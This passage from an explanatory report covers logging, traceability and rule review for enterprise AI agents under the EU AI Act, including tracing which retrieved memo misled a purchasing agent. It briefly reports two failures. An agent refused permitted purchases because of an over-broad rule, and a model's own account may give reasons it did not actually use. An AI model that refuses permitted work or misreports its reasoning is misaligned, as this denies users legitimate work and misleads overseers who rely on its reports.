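| Versions and validity | March: $5,000, in force again since September. June: $10,000, in force until September |
| Conflict noticed | The March and June memos give different limits |
| Rule that decided | The September memo withdraws the June change |
| Result | The order needs a director's signature |

If the agent had missed the September memo, the list would contain only the other two, and the deciding rule might be "use the newest memo". A reviewer who knows about the September change could spot the mistake in seconds, but anyone else would find the explanation convincing. The record therefore can't replace knowledge of the job.

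Software can record the first two entries reliably if the documents have version numbers and dates. The conflict and the deciding rule are harder to record reliably because they usually come from the model's account, which may give a reason the model didn't use or miss a conflict. If the company states in advance which source takes precedence, as in Xu and Wu's added sentence, the reviewer can at least check the decision against that rule.

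### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging and oversight duties cover only high-risk systems and do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring. For AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws, they start on August 2, 2028. An ordinary purchasing agent would probably fall outside both groups.

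Systems already in use on those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

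According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The Commission's *Article 26* page states that the organization using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organization must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

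### Whether the log would show which document misled an agent

Article 12 requires "traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the Act never defines the word. Article 12 also doesn't explicitly require a log to list the documents an agent retrieved.

Legal interpretations differ on what logs the EU AI Act requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because they omit who was responsible for each decision and how people exercised oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a basic log may meet part of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence that somebody could oversee a particular decision, which Article 14 covers. This narrower reading seems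 closer to the text, since Article 12 mostly lists what logs are for and leaves their contents open. A European standard for logging is being prepared and may be more specific.

Even a log of every retrieved document would show only what the agent had in its context, not which document caused the mistake. Jarmak suggests finding the cause by removing a document and rerunning the task several times. If the agent answers $10,000 with the June memo and $5,000 without it, that memo is very likely the cause. This works only if the company has kept the full context, including the exact version of each document. A link to a wiki page isn't enough, because somebody may have corrected the page since the mistake.

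The investigation is harder when several agents share a task. One may retrieve the documents, another summarize them and a third make the decision. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which covers financial companies, concludes that the messages between agents must be the main record. Otherwise an investigator might see that the last agent received a wrong summary but not where it came from.

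The legal minimum of six months can also be too short. GM recalled the Cobalt seven years after the trooper's report, and a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had none left from the time of the report. Keeping logs longer costs money and increases the risk of exposing personal or confidential information, so the retention period should depend on how long a mistake could stay hidden.

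### Upkeep and approval

Vasilopoulos spent only about one to two hours a week keeping the game's documents up to date, but this was a part-time project whose one developer knew about every change. In a company with 5,000 rules, reviewing each one for five minutes once a year would take about 417 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. Much of that time would go to rules that no agent uses, so it makes sense to review the most frequently retrieved rules more often and the rest rarely.

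Someone with hundreds of proposed rules to approve may stop reading them. The EU AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of this risk, called automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. But a reviewer can be aware of the risk and still be too busy to read the rules.

AI can only partly help review the rules. According to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), AI reviewers of instruction files focus too much on structure, style and completeness. The errors that matter include outdated rules and rules that don't match the project. The paper suggests that the AI should gather background and ask the responsible person specific questions, then let that person decide.

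Approval can make a wrong rule more harmful. In the SAP Signavio test, an atom with too broad a scope made the agent refuse permitted purchases. If an expert had approved that atom without comparing it with its source, every agent in the company could have received it as an official rule. The agents would have seen the atom instead of the original page, where an exception in the next paragraph might have revealed the mistake.

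The researchers found the faulty atom because they had requests with known right answers. A company could likewise test each new rule on a few past cases before approving it, including some that the rule should not affect. The approval record could list the test cases and name whoever compared the rule with its source, much as WikiTrace links a lesson to the attempt behind it.
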